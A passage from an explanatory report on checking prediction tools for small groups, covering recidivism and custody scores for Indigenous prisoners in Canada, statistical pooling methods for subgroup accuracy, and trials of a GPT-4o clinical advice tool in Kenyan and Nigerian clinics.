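At a score of 2, the norm fits Indigenous men well and overestimates the risk of White men. At higher scores it overestimates the risk of both groups, although these estimates are rough because few men reoffended. Static-2002R did worse. Between scores of 3 and 9, its norm rises from 13% to 36%, but the reoffending rate among Indigenous men rose only from 16% to 26%, so the score separated higher-risk from lower-risk Indigenous men less well than it should.

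The researchers judged Static-99R's calibration acceptable for Indigenous men because the differences from the norms were not statistically significant, which is weak support when there are few recidivism events. At a score of 2, the ten-year norm was 19%, and the observed rate was 12% among Indigenous men and 10% among White men. The difference from the norm was significant for White men and narrowly missed significance for Indigenous men (a test statistic of 3.64, where 3.84 was needed). The two groups were almost equally far from the norm, and the Indigenous group passed mainly because it was smaller.

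Some items also seemed to predict reoffending differently for Indigenous men. White men who were older at release were less likely to reoffend (AUC 0.62), but among Indigenous men age made almost no difference (0.51). Static-99R gives older men lower scores, so it may underestimate the risk of older Indigenous men and overestimate that of younger ones. This would be concept shift, because the relationship between age and risk would differ between the two groups. But the finding is based on 59 Indigenous men who reoffended, and the researchers compared about twenty items, so one or two differences could be due to chance.

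Lee and colleagues note that their profession has no agreed limit for how much difference between groups is acceptable, and they suggest judging it by the decision at stake. A parole board that refuses release above a 5% risk will refuse a man whether his risk is 20% or 30%, so an error of that size won't affect its decision, but it would if the limit were 25%. By that test, Static-99R could mislead a board with a 25% limit, because the norm for a score of 6 is 26% and the rate among Indigenous men with that score was about 20%.

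### How to pool small studies

None of the five samples was large enough to say much alone. The smallest had five Indigenous men who reoffended within five years. Meta-analysis combines such studies into one estimate, usually by weighting each study by its precision. If study *i* has the result $y_i$ with standard error $SE_i$, the pooled result is

$$\hat{y}=\frac{\sum w_i\,y_i}{\sum w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{SE_i^2}$$

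and its standard error is $1/\sqrt{\sum w_i}$. For Static-99R over five years, this gives the 0.61 in the table. The sample of 400 men gets 66% of the weight.

This is a fixed-effect analysis, the kind Lee and colleagues used. It treats every study as measuring the same true value, so that only chance makes the results differ. A random-effects analysis allows the true value to vary from place to place, with a standard deviation called τ. Its weights are

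$$w_i^*=\frac{1}{SE_i^2+\tau^2}$$

Adding the same τ² to every study makes the weights more equal, so one large study dominates less. The pooled interval also becomes wider, because each study now tells us about its own location as well as about the average. The usual way to estimate τ starts with how much the *k* results differ from the fixed-effect average:

$$Q=\sum w_i\,(y_i-\hat{y})^2,\qquad \tau^2=\max\left(0,\ \frac{Q-(k-1)}{\sum w_i-\sum w_i^2/\sum w_i}\right)$$

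If the samples differ only by chance, *Q* will be about *k* − 1. For the five Static-99R samples, *Q* is about 0.5 and *k* − 1 is 4, so τ is zero and the two methods give the same result.

But five small studies can easily miss real variation. Suppose the true AUC varies between places with a τ of 0.05. *Q* would then average only a little over 5, and it would have to exceed 9.5 to be statistically significant. With that τ, the large sample's weight falls from 66% to 49%, and the pooled AUC is 0.60 with an interval from 0.52 to 0.69. The range to expect in a new place is wider still, about 0.47 to 0.73. A prison in a region that supplied none of the data should look at this last range. (Partial pooling applies the same idea to small groups within one dataset.)

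### Two reviews with different emphases

The meta-analysis *Too risky to use, or too risky not to?* (Olver and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 91 studies of 22 tools, covering 59,693 Indigenous people and 237,729 others, most of them White. Most tools predicted reoffending moderately well, but many were significantly less accurate for one group than for the other, especially tools based on fixed facts such as criminal history. A second meta-analysis, *Risk assessment and recidivism among Indigenous and non-Indigenous persons* (2025), combined 45 studies of 86,409 people and found similar accuracy in both groups. The median correlation between score and reoffending was 0.28 for Indigenous people and 0.29 for the others. If half the people in a study reoffend, these correlations correspond to AUCs of about 0.66 and 0.67.

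The choice of tools explains much of the difference in emphasis. The 2025 review covered only three families of widely studied tools, and the 2024 review had already ranked tools from two of those families, the psychopathy checklists and the youth versions of the Level of Service scales, among the most accurate and the least uneven. The 2025 review also found considerable variation between studies, which a median does not show, and some evidence that total scores on the Level of Service scales, which rate things like criminal history, employment and drug use, predict less well for Indigenous people.

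The 2024 review's rankings are awkward for the prison service. Two of the five tools that Ewert challenged, PCL-R and VRS-SO, were among the best. The two weakest were tools he had not challenged, the Static Factors Assessment and the Dynamic Factors Identification and Analysis, which the service completes when prisoners arrive. Olver and colleagues acknowledge that some of them helped to write tools under review. Olver co-wrote VRS-SO.

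The main figures in both reviews do not show calibration, because neither a correlation nor an AUC measures it. *What We Know and Don't Know About Risk Assessment with Offenders*, by Gutierrez, Helmus and Hanson, describes a calibration problem that such figures can hide. The Ontario version of the Level of Service scale predicted reoffending moderately well for Indigenous people. But when researchers compared predicted with actual rates for 1,692 of them, the predictions were about right for people with medium and high scores and too low for people with low scores.

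"Indigenous" is also a very broad label, covering the Inuit, the Métis and about 617 First Nations communities that belong to some 50 nations. Most of the Indigenous men in the Static-99R study came from the Prairie provinces, and the researchers could not separate the three peoples. About 4% of Indigenous Canadians are Inuit. If the same share of the 599 men were Inuit, the sample had about 24 Inuit men, of whom perhaps four reoffended. That is too few to usefully measure Static-99R's accuracy for Inuit men.

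### When police records supply the answer

All of these studies measure reoffending by recorded arrests, charges, convictions or returns to prison, so people who reoffend without being caught are counted as not reoffending. *Addressing Systemic Bias in Violence Risk Assessment* attributes the higher arrest and prosecution rates of minority groups to racial and economic disadvantage. If police and courts catch a larger share of the offences that Indigenous people commit, the records will exaggerate the difference in reoffending between Indigenous and non-Indigenous prisoners.

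Suppose 20% of the men in each of two groups reoffend, and the authorities catch half of the reoffenders in one group and 30% in the other. The recorded rates will be 10% and 6%, which are the rates for Indigenous and White men with a Static-99R score of 2. The real gap could therefore be zero if the authorities were about 1.8 times as likely to catch an Indigenous man who reoffended as a White man who did. The study has no evidence for or against this. A researcher can at least report how large the difference in detection would have to be to overturn a result, much as the retinal screening researchers calculated bounds for patients with no usable grade.

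Unequal policing could raise or lower the AUC. Gutierrez and colleagues mention that inflated reoffending rates could make it harder to tell high-risk from low-risk people. But the same policing adds to a person's criminal record, which raises the score. If police watch some people closely both before and after prison, those people will have higher scores and more recorded reoffending, and the tool will look accurate partly because the same bias affects its inputs and the outcome it predicts.

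This does not mean that prisons would do better without scores. Gutierrez and colleagues describe a study of the Static Factors Assessment, in which staff rate a prisoner's risk after completing a checklist of 137 items. Staff rated 59% of Indigenous prisoners as high-risk, compared with 38% of others. Among prisoners with the same number of items against them, the odds of a high rating were still 1.3 times as high for Indigenous prisoners. Adding up the criminal history items predicted reoffending better than the staff's overall judgement. Gutierrez and colleagues support continuing to use validated tools until research explains the differences in accuracy. That seems reasonable if the alternative is unaided judgement, but a tool's risk estimates still need to be checked before anyone trusts them.

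### The Custody Rating Scale

The prison service has since retested another tool, the Custody Rating Scale, which recommends minimum, medium or maximum security for each new prisoner. The scale has twelve items in two parts. One part uses items such as past incidents and escapes to assess likely behaviour in prison, and the other uses items such as sentence length and earlier convictions to assess risk to the public. A high score on either part leads to a maximum-security recommendation, which staff can override.

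In *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Men Offenders*, McKendy, Woodard and Keown (2023) tested the scale on 5,967 Indigenous men who began new sentences between 2013 and 2019.

| Scale's recommendation | Share of men | Involved in any incident | Guilty of a serious disciplinary charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 19% | 39% | 13% |
| Medium | 60% | 68% | 42% |
| Maximum | 21% | 93% | 70% |

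The AUC for any incident was 0.70, with a narrow interval of 0.69 to 0.71 because the sample had nearly 6,000 men. Among 2,023 men who had returned to prison after a failed release, the AUC was only 0.58. McKendy and colleagues concluded that the results affirm the scale's predictive validity for Indigenous men starting new sentences.

The table shows that the scale ranks these men in a sensible order, but the outcome is crude because "any incident" also counts men whom the records list as victims. The prison a man is sent to may also affect his record, since he meets different people there and staff may watch him more or less closely. A sepsis alert can similarly change the outcome it predicts.

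Ranking also doesn't show whether the scale over-classifies Indigenous prisoners, meaning that it places them in higher security than their behaviour warrants. Suppose an item that reflects poverty adds ten points to the score of every member of one group. The order within the group and the AUC stay the same, but more of the group now scores above the cut-off for maximum security. Gutierrez and colleagues are right that higher average scores alone don't show bias, since one group may really have more risk factors. To test for over-classification, researchers would have to compare Indigenous and other prisoners with the same score. If the Indigenous prisoners were involved in fewer incidents, the scale would be overestimating their risk. The 2023 report on Indigenous men doesn't make this comparison.

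Staff sent some men to minimum security although the scale had recommended a higher level, and 41% of them were involved in an incident, compared with 71% of men whom both the scale and the staff rated as medium. Staff may have been good at choosing whom to move down, or minimum security may itself lead to fewer incidents. If the second explanation is right, some of the men in medium security did not need to be there. Separating the two explanations would require an experiment or a careful comparison of very similar men placed at different levels.

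### The lawsuit over women's security levels

The argument that the Custody Rating Scale over-classifies prisoners is now before the courts on behalf of Indigenous women. The Correctional Service of Canada's own research supports the scale. Barnum and Gobeil (2012) found no evidence that it over-classified Aboriginal women (*Revalidation of the custody rating scale for aboriginal and non-aboriginal women offenders*). McKendy, Woodard and Keown later tested it on 708 women starting new sentences and 290 returning after a failed release (*Revalidation of the custody rating scale for Indigenous women offenders*). The service's summary of that study reports that the scale still has predictive validity for Indigenous women at intake.

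Aileen Michel and another former plaintiff claim that the scale overstates the risk of Indigenous women, and that studies have shown this since 2004. One of their main objections is to "street stability", an item that covers employment, education, family relationships and housing, and counts in both parts of the scale. They argue that colonisation has left Indigenous people worse off on all of these, so the item raises their security level because of a history of disadvantage. Since 2019, Canadian law has required the prison service to consider this history in decisions about Indigenous prisoners, and has barred it from using the history to raise their assessed risk.

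In 2023 the Federal Court refused to let the case go ahead as a class action. It found that the claim gave too few facts, and that wardens decide each woman's security level individually, using much more than the scale. It made no finding on whether the scale was valid. In *Michel v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2025), decided in March, the Federal Court of Appeal agreed that the claim was too thin, but allowed Michel to rewrite it and apply once more, using the same evidence. Schofield (2025) reports in *Federal Court of Appeal decision keeps class action alive* that the appeal judges accepted that a tool could discriminate against a group without harming every member, so a pattern of over-classification might be a question for the whole class. This matters because statistics can show that a scale overestimates a group's risk, but can rarely show that it misjudged a particular woman.

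The government does not dispute that Indigenous women, as a group, have higher security classifications than other women in its prisons. Michel's lawyer, Jason Gratl, who also represented Ewert, estimates that the class would have about 1,000 members. The 2025 ruling did not decide whether the scale overstates Indigenous women's risk.

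## Accuracy estimates for patient groups of fewer than 25 people

The Static-99R study probably included too few Inuit men to measure the score's accuracy for them. Hospital data have the same problem once an analyst divides patients by more than one characteristic. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) give an example in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, using public records of diabetes patients at 130 US hospitals. They drew a sample of 5,000 patients, about as many as a hospital might have for checking a model. It included 2,689 women, 620 of them over 80, and only 6 of those 620 were Hispanic. Dividing the sample by sex, age band and race or ethnicity gave 32 groups. Eight had fewer than ten patients, and nearly half had fewer than 25.

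Analysts usually drop groups of fewer than 25 patients or merge them into a category called "other". If they drop a group, readers of the results can't tell whether the software works for it. If they merge groups, high accuracy in one can hide low accuracy in another. For example, if the software is right for nine of ten patients in one group and five of ten in another, the merged accuracy is 70%, which is too low for the first group and too high for the second.

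In *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data*, Feeney, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested a model that grades the narrowing of a heart valve, using a set of 599 heart ultrasound scans from a Boston hospital. The set included 505 scans of White patients, 43 of Asian patients, 27 of Black patients and 17 of Latino patients, and each test set had only three to eight scans from each of the smaller groups. The model's accuracy, averaged over the three grades of disease, was 74% for White patients (interval 63% to 84%) and 63% for Black patients, with an interval of 0% to 100%, so wide that it rules nothing out. Feeney and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient.

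### Partial pooling

An analyst who keeps a small group in the analysis has two imperfect guides to the software's accuracy for it. The group's own result comes from the right people but is imprecise. The overall result is precise but comes mostly from other people. Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the two:

$$\text{pooled estimate}=w\times\text{own result}+(1-w)\times\text{overall result},\qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}$$

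Here *n* is the number of patients in the group and σ² is the variance of one patient's result, so the variance of the group's own result is σ²/*n*. If each prediction is either right or wrong, and the software is right 80% of the time, σ² is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. The standard deviation of the software's true accuracy across groups is τ, which has the same role here as it did in pooling studies of a recidivism score from different places.

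The formula for *w* weights each estimate by one over its variance, as that pooling did. The group's own result has variance σ²/*n*. The overall result, used as a guess at one group's accuracy, has variance τ², because groups typically differ from the average by τ. The group's own result therefore gets (*n*/σ²)/(*n*/σ² + 1/τ²) of the total weight, which simplifies to *w*.

Suppose the software is right for 13 of 20 patients in a group (65%) and for 80% of patients overall, and that τ, the standard deviation of true accuracy between groups, is 0.05. With σ² = 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, the variance of the group's own result is 0.16/20 = 0.008, so its standard error is about 9 percentage points. The weight *w* on that result is 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.008), or 0.24, and the pooled estimate is 0.24 × 65% + 0.76 × 80%, or about 76%. The standard error of the pooled estimate is the square root of *w*σ²/*n*,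 or about 4 points, which is about half that of the group's own result. Getting the same precision from the group's own data would take 84 patients.

The weight also equals *n*/(*n* + σ²/τ²), which here is 20/(20 + 64). Partial pooling therefore gives the same answer as adding 64 imaginary patients to the 20 real ones and assuming the software was right for 80% of the imaginary ones.

Analysts usually estimate τ from how much the groups' results differ, as in the recidivism meta-analysis. When that estimate is zero, every group's accuracy estimate equals the overall result, however badly the software did on that group's patients. An estimate of zero can easily occur with many tiny groups, as it can with a few small studies.

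### When the new group is the exception

If the software's true accuracy for this group is 65%, pooled estimates from many different samples of 20 patients would average 76%, which is 11 points too high. In the worked example, the 95% interval around the pooled estimate runs from 68% to 85%, so it would exclude the true value. Even if the software had been wrong for all 20 patients, the pooled estimate would have been 61%.

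The group's own result is also unreliable, with a typical error of about 11 points, compared with about 12 for the pooled estimate. But it is about as likely to be too low as too high, while the pooled estimate is almost always too high. A clinic that relied on the pooled estimate would consistently overestimate the software's accuracy for these patients.

The size of the bias depends on τ, which the analyst learns from other groups.

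| Assumed τ | Weight on the group's 20 patients | Pooled estimate | Standard error | Excess if the truth is 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5% | 79% | 2 points | 14 points |
| 0.05 | 24% | 76% | 4 points | 11 points |
| 0.10 | 56% | 72% | 7 points | 7 points |
| 0.15 | 74% | 69% | 8 points | 4 points |

A smaller τ reduces the standard error but increases the bias, so the estimate in the table with the smallest standard error is also the most biased.

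If τ is 0.05 and the new group is like the others, partial pooling has a smaller typical error than the group's own result unless the group's true accuracy is more than about 13 points below average. Fewer than one group in 200 would be that far below. Statisticians call this likeness exchangeability, meaning that before seeing the data, the analyst has no reason to expect one group to differ from the average more than another. According to *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models* (2012), this requirement is why nobody would use butterfly populations and sports car sales to improve estimates of success rates at New York hospitals. Exchangeability is doubtful for a group that contributed nothing to the software's development, because its absence is a reason to expect the software to do worse on it.

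Partial pooling reduces the average error over all groups, but it can increase the error for the groups furthest from the average. *Individual Shrinkage for Random Effects* (2023) calls this the "tyranny of the majority". It matters more in health care than in many other uses because a safety check is meant to find the groups furthest below average.

### Borrowing from the most similar patients

The simple formula pulls every group's estimate towards one overall average. Several newer methods instead pull each estimate towards the results of similar patients, such as those of the same age or sex.

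In *Model-based metrics*, Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) fit a second model, called the evaluation model, to predict the score the software will give a patient from the patient's age, sex, race, other health measurements and true outcome. The prediction for a 45-year-old Black man therefore draws on data from younger Black men and from White men of his own age. The researchers then use the evaluation model to simulate many scores for each group and compute the group's AUC or positive predictive value from those scores.

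Tests of the method used simulated heart disease scores for five million people, based on a US national health survey, and 96,229 hospital admissions of diabetes patients. Each test compared estimates from samples of a few thousand with the true figures, computed from the full data. The gains over using each group's own data were largest in the smallest groups. However, many of the method's intervals were too narrow. In the diabetes data, 95% intervals from a group's own patients contained the true AUC 95% of the time, compared with 89% for intervals from an evaluation model with pairwise combinations of characteristics and only 22% for those from the crudest evaluation model.

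As a safeguard, Miller and colleagues test whether the evaluation model predicts each group's held-out scores better than a smoothed histogram of that group's own scores. If it does not, they advise revising the model or going back to the group's own data. In the simulations, this check caught an evaluation model that ignored how race and age combine and was much less accurate than the groups' own results. With 20 patients, though, the histogram predicts poorly, so a wrong evaluation model might still beat it.

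Herlihy and colleagues' structured regression method uses each group's measured result instead of individual scores. It predicts that result from the group's age band, sex, race and average medical history, and includes a separate term for each of the 32 groups. A penalty discourages large terms. With no penalty, the method returns each group's own result, and with a very large one, it returns the overall average. Cross-validation sets a penalty in between by repeatedly fitting the method on part of the data and testing it on the rest.

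Herlihy and colleagues tested structured regression on a model that refers the fifth of diabetes patients at highest risk of returning to hospital within 30 days. Over 20 samples of 5,000, they compared estimates of six measures with the true values from 73,988 admissions. Structured regression was substantially more accurate than the groups' own results or model-based metrics, above all for groups of 25 or fewer. But partial pooling with the simple formula did about as well, as did James–Stein, a related method that pulls all groups towards the average by the same proportion. The main advantage of structured regression is that its intervals contained the truth about as often as they should while being up to 20% narrower than the standard ones. Narrowing an interval by 20% is equivalent to adding about 56% more patients, which is useful but would make a group of 20 equivalent to only 31.

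They also found no detectable difference between groups in the share of readmitted patients the model had failed to refer. They warn that this reflects the small samples and isn't evidence that the model serves all groups equally.

In a second test using speech recognition software, structured regression moved the highest and lowest group error rates towards the average. Black men had the highest error rate, so the method made the software look better for the group it served worst. The adjustment was larger when the researchers counted 105 speakers instead of 4,282 recordings, because recordings from the same speaker are correlated, like data from a patient's two eyes.

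How much pooling helps depends mostly on the information it uses. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of question from about 27 marked answers per type. Estimates based only on a type's own answers were typically off by 8.2 points, and pooling towards one overall average barely improved them. Grouping related types and accounting for question difficulty, measured by how many earlier models had answered correctly, reduced the typical error to 5.9 points. For a clinic, the equivalent of question difficulty would be something that predicts where the software fails, such as image quality.

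The intervals of Kawano and colleagues contained the true value 93% to 95% of the time on average across all 34 types. This average is weak evidence that the intervals are reliable for one unusual group, because intervals that always contained the true value for 32 types and never did for the other two would average 94%.

### The same group at other sites

*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) adds data from other places that use the same software. It treats a group's result as the sum of an overall effect, an effect for each characteristic and an effect for their combination. For example, the error rate for women over 64 would be the overall rate plus adjustments for women, for people over 64 and for women over 64 in particular. SureMap sets the weight of each part using Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that estimates a method's average error from the same data the method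 uses, so no patients have to be set aside.

With data from a single place, SureMap gave more accurate estimates than four other methods on the diabetes records and on a test of a language model that guessed people's incomes. Those methods were using each group's own results, the overall average, James–Stein and structured regression. On a speech recognition dataset, SureMap roughly tied with James–Stein. The gains were again largest in small groups.

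Combining data from several places gave larger gains. The researchers trained an income classifier on Californian census data and used it in 49 other states and Puerto Rico. With a tenth of the data, combining information across states roughly halved the typical state's error compared with using each group's own result, and it helped in 48 of the 50 places. On 20 sets of speech recordings, combining information cut the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Data from just one other place were enough to beat every method that used a single place.

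For a group that the developers never sampled, the most promising kind of borrowing uses results from the same population at other sites. If six remote health services use the same retinal software, each can improve its estimate of the software's accuracy with results from Aboriginal patients at the other five instead of city patients at its own referral hospital. The services would only have to share each group's average result and number of patients, not individual records.

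Khodak and colleagues tested SureMap by treating each group's error rate in the full dataset as the true rate. They left out groups with fewer than 40 people in that dataset, presumably because even the full data could not show the true rate for them. So nobody has measured how well SureMap works for the rarest groups, which is where small communities most need evidence. The researchers also warn that their estimates tend to understate disparities, which could make software look fairer than it is, and they advise readers to examine the intervals as well.

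### Adding patients without a known outcome

A clinic may have confirmed outcomes for 20 patients and the software's scores for thousands. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, use the patients with confirmed outcomes (the labelled patients) in each group to learn how outcomes relate to scores and other characteristics, then estimate the likely outcomes of the group's unlabelled patients. In two audits of medical software, this cut the variance of the estimates by about half, as doubling the number of labelled patients would. The method uses only a group's own patients to learn this relationship, so it needs enough labelled patients in every group.

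Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, describe a method called SSME that needs fewer labels. It uses the scores of several models that predict the same outcome. If the models are reasonably accurate, plotting one model's scores against another's, with a point for each patient, shows one cloud of patients with the disease and another of patients without it. The clouds are visible even when few patients are labelled as having the disease or not, and those labels show which cloud is which.

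SSME first estimates each unlabelled patient's chance of having the disease. From those chances it estimates the shapes of the two clouds, patients with the disease and patients without it, then uses the shapes to update the chances. It repeats these two steps 1,000 times. It then draws a diagnosis for each unlabelled patient at random using the final chances, computes the accuracy or AUC as if the diagnoses were real, and averages the results over many draws.

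With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples, SSME's error was on average 5.1 times smaller than the error from using the 20 labelled examples alone, across five prediction tasks in medicine, chemistry and online comments. It estimated accuracy to within 1.5 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for the next-best method. The advantage shrank from 5.6 times with 20 labels to 1.6 times with 100.

Three of the tasks used MIMIC-IV, a set of records from about 418,000 emergency visits in the Boston area. Shanmugam and colleagues estimated accuracy within groups for one of these tasks, in which nine models predicted which patients would die in hospital or need intensive care within 12 hours. Compared with using the labelled patients alone, the error in SSME's estimates was 5.3 times smaller for groups defined by sex, 2.6 times smaller for race and 2.4 times smaller for age.

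The baseline in this comparison is weaker than it looks, because only 6% of the patients had the outcome, so 20 labelled patients would include about one case. Many groups had no labelled patients, so the researchers used the result for all labelled patients as the baseline for those groups. A rival method that recalibrates one model at a time did nearly as well as SSME for age and race, but clearly worse for sex.

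SSME's group estimates also depend on scores relating to outcomes in the same way in every group, an assumption that the MIMIC-IV test could hardly challenge. SSME learns this relationship from all patients together, then applies it to each group. Suppose that 8% of all patients with certain scores become critically ill, but 20% do in one group because its members' earlier illnesses are missing from the records. SSME will still use 8% for that group, so it will underestimate the number of missed cases. Using nine models does not help if they all make the same mistake, and these nine were trained on the same hospital's records. The average correlation between their scores was 0.85.

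The labelled patients must also be typical of the unlabelled ones. Shanmugam and colleagues tested SSME only under this condition, which a clinic doesn't meet if it confirms diagnoses mainly in its sickest patients. In a study of users' ratings of chatbot replies, Kawano and colleagues made rejected replies about twice as likely to be sampled as others, and the estimates stayed biased however many ratings they added. A clinic should therefore choose at random which patients to label.

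### Hiding a group whose accuracy is known

Each method can be trusted for a group outside the source data only under a condition that the other groups' data cannot confirm.

| Method | What has to be true of the new group | What a clinic can check |
|---|---|---|
| Partial pooling | Its accuracy differs from the average no more than other groups' accuracy does | Whether its own patients already carry most of the weight |
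| Model-based metrics | Its scores depend on age, sex and outcome as in other groups | Whether the evaluation model predicts its held-out scores |
| Structured regression | The effects of age, sex and medical history carry over to it | Whether the estimate stays close to its own result as labels accumulate |
| SureMap with several sites | The software does about as well for it at other sites | Whether other sites' results for the group agree |
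| SSME | A given set of scores means the same risk as in other groups | Outcomes in a random sample of its patients |

A clinic or developer can test any of these methods on a group with hundreds of labelled patients. It hides all but 20 of them, estimates τ and the method's other parameters from the remaining groups, and applies the method to the 20. It then compares the estimated accuracy with the accuracy in the group's full data, and repeats this with many random sets of 20 and with every large group in turn.

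In the invented example below, the software has been tested on six large groups. For each group, the third column gives the average pooled estimate when the analyst hides that group and then uses 20 of its patients.

| Hidden group | True accuracy | Average pooled estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 80% | −4 points |
| B | 82% | 79% | −3 points |
| C | 81% | 79% | −2 points |
| D | 80% | 79% | −1 point |
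| E | 78% | 78% | 0 points |
| F | 66% | 80% | +14 points |

The estimate for group F is 14 points too high, even though the average size of these errors is only 4 points, less than half the 9-point standard error of a result from 20 patients. With F hidden, the other five groups are so alike that τ is about 0.02, which gives F's own patients a weight of only 6%. A clinic should therefore look at the worst row instead of the average, and give most attention to the known groups that differ most from the rest, such as patients at a rural site or those who speak another language.

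If the hidden groups are small, their measured accuracy is uncertain, so part of each apparent error in an accuracy estimate is due to chance. Kawano and colleagues found that simple comparisons with held-out data overstated the error several times over, and they derived a correction.

Hiding a group's results is also an easier test than using the software on a new group, because the software may have learned from the hidden group during training. A developer can make the test harder by retraining the software without the group, as the British covid-19 researchers did with each region. A clinic that buys finished software can't do this, so it should expect the software to be less accurate for a group the developers never sampled than the test suggests. Even if the new group were no different in kind from the six in the table, it would have a one in seven chance of having the lowest accuracy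 of all.

For a group with no labelled patients, *w* is zero, and the pooled estimate is only a prediction from other people's results. Kawano and colleagues do not settle when such predictions are reliable. With 20 labelled patients, a clinic can at least report the group's own result, the pooled estimate and *w* together. In the worked example these are 65%, 76% and 24%. If the clinic had set a minimum accuracy of 75%, only the pooled estimate would meet it, so the clinic's decision would depend on the 64 imaginary patients.

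By the formula from the Perth retinal study, about 50 labelled patients are enough to distinguish a true accuracy of 65% from one of 80% four times in five. This clinic would need to label 30 more patients to reach that number.

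## A language model in Kenyan clinics, graded by few experts and many machines

A retinal grade can be compared with a specialist's grade, and a recidivism score with a court record. But when a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, tells a clinician that a child's cough doesn't need an antibiotic, someone who knows both medicine and the clinic has to read the advice and judge it. Such people are scarce and expensive, so researchers increasingly have another language model do most of the grading.

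### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of the patients. In January 2025 Penda built OpenAI's GPT-4o model into its patient records software as a tool called AI Consult. When a clinical officer finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the model the notes so far and a summary of relevant guidelines. The model returns a colour. Green means no concern, yellow offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore, and red is a warning that the clinician has to acknowledge before going on. The clinician still makes every decision.

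Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied almost 40,000 visits to 15 of the clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly chosen half of the clinical officers in each clinic to get the tool, so 57 had it and 49 did not. The software ran in silent mode for the second group.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, then read the notes of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which group each came from. They rated the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that the panel found a treatment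 error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

The effect depended on more than the model. In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, which chance could explain. Penda then began coaching clinicians and showing them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The alert colours were informative but far from reliable. Physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits that ended on a red treatment alert and 34% of those that ended on green.

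Patients did not clearly do better with the tool. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Their answers also may not reflect the quality of care, since patients given an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (8%) than those given only appropriate ones (12%).

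OpenAI paid for the study, chose the physicians and took part in the analysis.

### Why advice is harder to mark than a score

A risk score gives one number per patient, which a researcher can compare with one outcome. AI Consult may comment several times on a single visit, and some comments may be right and others wrong. It has no cut-off to adjust or AUC to calculate. Graders have to decide what counts as good advice, usually on several criteria, and physicians often disagree.

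Graders also need local knowledge. A treatment that is correct in principle can be useless in a rural clinic that doesn't stock the drug. Penda's clinicians asked for advice that followed Kenyan guidelines and used locally available drugs. One complained that the tool flagged injections in red even after the notes showed that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. A grader who has never worked in such a clinic could miss these problems.

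Physicians who grade notes also see only what the clinician wrote. AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, they wrote about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 in the other group. Part of the improvement may therefore be in the notes rather than the care.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that could tell the two apart. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers saw 660 patients. The worker wrote a care plan for each patient, read a language model's comments and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient. For 491 of the patients, physicians also compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. Laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia provided another check.

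The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said they found the advice helpful. Academic physicians who only read the notes preferred the revised plans. The physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and the revised plans were no closer to their own plans. The advice removed some malaria tests that would have been negative, but it added negative tests for the other two conditions and didn't significantly raise the number of cases detected. The problem was partly missing information. The model's advice improved when the researchers gave it the symptoms the physician had noted, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the workers' plans and the physicians'.

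The Kano findings don't refute the Nairobi result, because the staff had different training and Penda had spent months adjusting its tool. But physicians measured the reductions in error at Penda by reading notes, the same kind of evidence that proved too favourable in Kano.

### A randomised trial with patient outcomes

A later trial at Penda, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (June 2026), measured patient outcomes. It randomised 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to higher-level care, and a missed diagnosis. Six family physicians with 10 to 16 years' experience in Kenya decided which cases counted as treatment failure. The Gates Foundation paid for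 the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the study.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times those without it, but the interval, 0.55 to 1.08, included 1, or no difference. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients saw a clinician who had the tool.

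The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. Their estimate is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. For events as rare as hospitalisation and death, detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinician who credits the tool with prompting her to catch an infant's heart defect, but a trial of this size can't show how often that happens.

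The Kenyan panel found better notes in the group with the tool, where the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.7 times as high. It also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of these cases. Good advice may do little for patients if clinicians follow only part of it, and testing the model alone would not reveal this.

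### Benchmarks from African clinics

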